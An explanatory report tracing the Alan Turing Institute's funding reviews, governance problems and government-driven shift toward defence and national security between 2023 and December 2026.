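In June 2023 Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, published a joint report on AI policy. They said the Alan Turing Institute had not kept the UK at the cutting edge of AI, and recommended winding it down. They also wanted a new laboratory, called Sentinel, to research and test safe AI. The AI Safety Institute took on much of that work five months later, but ministers kept the Turing.

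EPSRC was already reviewing the institute when the report came out. To make its case, the institute submitted five "Jewels in the Crown": its work on engineering, its guidance on AI ethics and standards, its partnership with the defence and security services, short research projects for doctoral students, and AI UK, its annual showcase. Several had practical results. Rolls-Royce, for example, used software from one project to improve the design of jet engines. But none of the five involved building or testing the largest AI models. Blair and Hague's criticism was fair if "cutting edge" meant those models. That is a narrow test for an institute that the government had asked to convene researchers, write guidance and apply AI to public problems.

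### The quinquennial review

EPSRC reviews its institutes to decide whether and how to fund them. Its review of the Alan Turing Institute ran from May to December 2023 and was published in April 2024. Nick Jennings, the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired a panel with six other external members and an adviser from EPSRC. They read the institute's documents and interviewed about 60 people, more than half of them the institute's own staff, board members or advisers. UKRI separately audited the institute's governance and use of grants.

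The panel was independent but not wholly detached. Two members came from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, one of the institute's partners, and the panel's adviser was the EPSRC official it reported to. The panel was nevertheless critical of the institute.

The panel found "clear value" in the institute's work and praised the quality of its research. The institute's best projects would have been difficult for a single university to run. In Project Bluebird, the institute worked with the air traffic control service NATS on an AI system to control a section of airspace. A laboratory it shared with the Royal Statistical Society brought together experts from across the country to answer government questions about COVID-19. Industrial partners valued being able to reach academics at many universities through a single organisation.

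Universities outside the institute's network were less impressed, and some said it competed with them for grants and did work they could have done themselves. The panel also heard the opposite view and did not settle the disagreement, but it concluded, in a milder version of Blair and Hague's criticism, that not all of the institute's programmes added something new.

The panel traced much of the trouble to the founders' 2015 agreement. The agreement drew the board into operational decisions and gave each member a veto, which made change slow and difficult. It also gave the founding universities control that was hard to justify, since they no longer provided core funding. EPSRC was also partly at fault, because for the previous couple of years it had funded the institute one year at a time, which made it risky to start longer programmes. The panel advised UKRI not to use the same model for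 another institute without understanding the consequences.

The panel found that some government departments trusted the institute's policy advice, while others said it could not always respond in the way or at the speed they needed, even though it placed staff in departments. The panel called the institute's guidance on AI for policy makers a significant achievement, but the institute had no single process for checking the quality of advice issued under its name. The panel also wanted a register of interests, and noted that work for defence partners might conflict with the institute's commitment to responsible innovation.

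Nobody had settled whether advising the government was one of the institute's main jobs, and the panel did not think it could decide this itself. If ministers wanted the institute to advise them on a large scale, they would have to give it a mandate from above EPSRC and much more money. The government had already built up its own staff by the time the panel finished its report.

The panel recommended five more years of core funding, of at least £15 million a year, on four conditions:

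1. a new constitution, by the end of 2024, that ended the founding universities' control and let the institute act for the whole country;
2. a clearer account of what its new strategy would achieve, by March 2024;
3. a plan for carrying out the strategy, with measures of success and a list of work to stop, also by March;
4. a five-year financial plan, by the same date.

The last condition reflected the panel's difficulty in telling how the institute spent its core grant. UKRI's auditors gave the institute's governance "moderate" assurance but its handling of grants only "limited" assurance, partly because staff did not fill in timesheets consistently. UKRI therefore decided to scrutinise the institute's final accounts for each grant more closely until the institute had put this right.

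Jean Innes, who became chief executive in 2023, accepted the findings. She replied in March 2024 that the institute had already updated and streamlined its constitutional documents, as the panel had demanded.

### The £100 million award

The same month, the chancellor awarded the institute £100 million over five years, as its funder UKRI reported in *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*. That is £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum. The award also ended the year-by-year funding that the panel had criticised, and gave Innes reason to think that the government had rejected Blair and Hague's advice.

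The award was tied to the institute's new strategy. UKRI said research would focus on health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security, and described past successes in all three. It did not say how much of the £100 million each area would receive.

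## The AI Opportunities Action Plan of 2025 and the turn to defence

Labour won the general election of July 2024, four months after the institute received its £100 million award. Within days the new government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a plan for AI. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, presented it to Parliament on 13 January 2025. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations, mostly on using AI to raise economic growth and improve public services. Only one concerns the institute, and it is vague. Six months later, ministers set out in a letter what they wanted from the institute.

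### One recommendation in fifty

Recommendation 30 asked the government to "consider the broader institutional landscape" and the institute's "full potential" to advance cutting-edge research, support the government's missions and attract talent from abroad. Clifford attached no task, budget or deadline to the recommendation. He also left open whether the institute was the right body for this work, since considering the wider landscape could lead ministers to give it to another organisation.

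Turing's name appears in three other places. Kyle mentioned Alan Turing in his foreword. Recommendation 22 was to expand the Turing AI Fellowships, which UKRI funds separately from the institute. A footnote cites a 2021 report by the institute for the statistic that only 22% of people working in AI and data science are women. When Clifford listed the country's strengths in AI, he named the AI Safety Institute and companies such as Google DeepMind and Wayve, and praised the universities, but did not mention the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI.

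The government's response came out the same day under the same title, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Ministers agreed with recommendation 30 and promised an update in autumn 2025. DSIT would work with the institute and UKRI towards the three aims. The response repeats these aims almost word for word but does not commit anyone to examining the wider landscape.

In January 2026 ministers published a progress report, also called *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), that did not mention the institute. In it they counted 38 of the 50 actions as met but did not say whether recommendation 30 was one of them.

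### The bodies that got the work

Most of the plan's large tasks went to units inside government, to universities with supercomputers, or to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Ministers gave the sums below in the progress report.

| Task | Who received it | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Expand public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 | DSIT, with supercomputers at the universities of Bristol and Cambridge | £2 billion |
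| Test advanced models and research their safety | AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025) | £240 million |
| Develop ways to check that AI systems work as claimed | DSIT, the AI Security Institute and NPL | £11 million for an innovation fund |
| Support British companies at the frontier of AI | Sovereign AI Unit, part of DSIT | Up to £500 million |
| Realise the Alan Turing Institute's potential | DSIT, with the institute and UKRI | No figure |

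A national institute might have expected to do some of this work. Clifford wanted the sovereign AI unit to identify the most strategically important areas of AI research and make "concentrated bets" on them. He wanted largely autonomous programme directors to allocate public computing time to promising projects. Hall and Pesenti had proposed in 2017 that the institute coordinate demand for computing, so this was the second time a government had placed such a job outside the institute.

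Recruitment followed the same pattern. Attracting international talent was one of three aims in recommendation 30, but Clifford separately proposed a team of government headhunters to find elite researchers for the AI Safety Institute, the sovereign AI unit and other public laboratories. By January 2026 this team had helped the AI Security Institute grow to more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

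The government did not explain these choices. Control is a likely reason, at least for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests public money in private companies and makes deals over data and computing. Ministers answer to Parliament for such decisions and would want to be able to direct the people who make them. They went further with the AI Safety Institute, announcing in January 2025 that they intended to make it a statutory body, but they had no similar plan for the Turing.

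### Kyle's letter of July 2025

In July 2025, Kyle wrote to Doug Gurr, the institute's chair. He said that defence and national security projects "should form a core" of its activities (quoted in UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand*, 2025) and that it should build closer relationships with the defence and intelligence services. According to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*, he wanted non-defence work "reoriented" to support the new focus and to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capabilities", meaning its ability to build and run important AI systems without depending on others. He also wanted the institute to do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do.

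Kyle also wanted an executive team whose background suited the new focus, and he raised the possibility of reviewing the institute's longer-term funding in 2026. Staff alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not do more on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

Within weeks, the institute agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, in a reply published by Gurr and Jean Innes, the chief executive, on 15 August. The institute was already cutting its list of projects and would now close, complete or spin out a "significant" number, as reported in The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty*.

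Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. According to Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift*, the board wanted her successor to work more closely with defence and security partners and to bring more expertise in the field into the leadership, including the board. This met much of what Kyle had asked for. He moved to another ministry soon afterwards, but his successors kept to the policy.

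### What independence meant

Kyle had no power to order any of this. The Stack reported that he acknowledged the institute's independence but argued that it had to give citizens value for money. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records two written answers to the House of Lords in which Patrick Vallance, the science minister, used both parts of this argument. On 18 September he referred to Kyle's letter and said the institute needed to take "further steps" away from a broad portfolio of projects. The next day, asked about the institute's charitable mission, he described it as an independent organisation that was handling its consultations on the cuts internally.

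The two answers are compatible in law, because a minister can tell a charity what the government would like to pay for and the trustees can decide whether to provide it. In practice the trustees had little room to refuse, because government grants and contracts supplied about three quarters of the institute's income. They could have told Kyle that health research served the charity's purposes better, but they would have risked losing the funding for that research.

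The timing was also awkward. UKRI had tied its five-year, £100 million award to three areas, and Kyle asked for a different balance between them after sixteen months. A charity may not change course simply because a funder later wants it to, so the trustees had to judge for themselves whether a stronger focus on defence was in the charity's interests.

Some staff doubted that the leadership was serving those interests. In the summer of 2025, a whistleblower complaint accused it of misusing public funds, creating a toxic working environment and failing to deliver the charity's mission, according to Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*. Only the last allegation bears directly on the mandate. The Charity Commission later reminded the board of its legal duties, according to The Guardian's *UK’s Leading AI Research Institute Told to Make ‘Significant’ Changes*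 (2026). Those duties include acting independently of the government, so the regulator and the ministers were making somewhat different demands of the trustees.

### One mission or several

The argument for a single mission is that £20 million a year is a small budget to spread across health, the environment and defence, particularly when many universities already work on all three. EPSRC's reviewers had doubted that all of the institute's programmes added something new. Gurr defended the changes on similar grounds, saying the institute would be "tightly focused on adding unique value for the UK", as quoted by Holyrood.

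Defence also fits Kyle's test of work that others cannot do. It often requires security-cleared staff, secure premises and partners who have built trust over years, all of which a university department would find hard to arrange for a single project. The institute already had such partners.

Some staff and academics thought the new mandate was too narrow for a national institute. Hall and Pesenti had wanted an institute for AI as a whole. People who used the institute's work on ethics, health and public services would get little from defence research, much of which is hard to publish. The 2023 reviewers had also warned that defence work could conflict with the institute's commitment to responsible innovation, a risk that grows as the share of defence work rises.

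Kyle's request also fitted poorly with the action plan. Clifford had wanted the institute to support the government's five missions, which included economic growth, clean energy and the health service. Two of the institute's three areas, health and the environment, matched a mission directly, but defence did not, although the government regarded national security as a foundation for all five. Kyle was therefore asking the institute to move away from areas where it could have served the plan he had commissioned.

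The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further and called for the institute to be rebuilt from scratch. The 2023 reviewers had traced much of the institute's trouble to its founding agreement and the way it was run. Unlike a new mission, a rebuild would address these problems. But the institute had since revised its constitution, and a rebuild would have put its existing partnerships at risk, including those in defence.

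The evidence that the institute should do fewer things is stronger than the evidence that it should choose defence. After months of interviews, EPSRC's reviewers recommended that it narrow its work, but they did not recommend a focus on defence. The case for that focus depends more on what ministers need than on the reviewers' findings about the institute's research.

In October 2025 the institute responded with a compromise, a new research programme organised around "high-impact missions" (Horton, 2025, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*). The institute appointed an RAF officer and put more weight on defence, but kept environment and health as the other two areas.

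### The midterm review of April 2026

The compromise lasted about five months. In April 2026 the institute's funder published the results of an independent review, under the mild title UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" and saw value in having a strong national institute. It nevertheless concluded that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". By strategic alignment it meant, roughly, how well the institute's work matched what the country needed from it. The panel made five main recommendations:

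1. a clear mission with a single purpose, and with national resilience, security and defence at its core;
2. stronger governance, and a more transparent way of setting priorities;
3. the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny;
4. closer engagement with key stakeholders, including seats for them on the board;
5. a framework for measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

The first recommendation aligned the funder with Kyle's position and reversed UKRI's policy of two years earlier, which had presented health, the environment and defence as areas of equal standing. The Guardian reported that the institute's work on health and the environment was being downgraded. A mission with defence "at its core" can still include other work, and "national resilience" is a broad term. A project to forecast floods or protect the electricity grid could qualify, but most medical research would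 be hard to fit in.

Several other recommendations concerned problems reviewers had raised before. In 2023 the reviewers could not tell how the institute spent its core grant, and more than two years later the institute still needed an agreed way to show that the money was well spent. The proposal on board seats requires care because board members owe their duty to the charity. A trustee from the defence ministry could explain what the armed forces needed, but could not lawfully take instructions from them on how to vote.

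UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and "critical success factors", which it would then have independently assessed. The new chief executive, George Williamson, was due to start in May, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. He would have about four months to produce both.

A follow-up review found that the institute was making "positive progress" towards better value for money and was on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (30 November 2026). The finding is favourable, but it concerns the institute's direction. If Williamson met the September deadline, his plan was only about two months old, too recent for the research under it to have produced much. The institute has yet to show that the new mission leads to better work,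 or that the value for money the panel found lacking in April has reached a satisfactory level.

### The position in December 2026

Andy Burnham's government scrapped DSIT, the ministry that set the new mandate, on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, as Times Higher Education reported in *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) confirmed that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. Science and innovation went to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, is now responsible for research funding, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The institute's core grant comes from UKRI through EPSRC, so BIST is ultimately responsible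 for it.

Responsibility for AI policy is more scattered. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, sits in both the Cabinet Office and BIST and attends cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Much of DSIT's digital work went to the culture department, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. In October, the Cabinet Office announced measures against AI risks with the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Neither BIST nor the Turing was among the issuing bodies, even though national security was by then supposed to be the Turing's main purpose.

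The institute has meanwhile changed how it describes itself. When it advertised for a new chair in July 2026, it said it developed AI to strengthen sovereign capability and resilience in defence, national security, climate and critical infrastructure. It mentioned neither health nor advice to policy makers. The chair must hold security clearance or be willing to obtain it. Of the nine other vacancies listed beside the advertisement, four were in defence and national security, two in environment and none in a health directorate. One of the defence posts was at AI for Data-Driven Advantage, a new research centre that the institute had set up to study how the armed forces can use AI. In October it advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, a senior post with a salary of up to £115,000. That work is closer to the large AI models that Blair and Hague had accused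 the institute of neglecting.

The institute still does some governance work. It remains a partner in the AI Standards Hub and has a Public Policy Programme. The Alan Turing Institute's *Impact* sets out the programme's record. Its best recent result came in late 2024, when the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, adopted a method that the institute's researchers had developed for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights. Adoption by an international body is firmer evidence of influence than a citation. But the adoption predates Kyle's letter, and the method came from the kind of work that now has no obvious place in the institute's mission.

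The government's priorities are clearest in its funding. Shortly before the October 2026 budget, ministers announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This came on top of £240 million from the 2025 spending review. The increase alone was larger than the Turing's entire five-year award of £100 million, although the sums may cover different periods and the Turing has other income. The same budget package included £100 million for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab.
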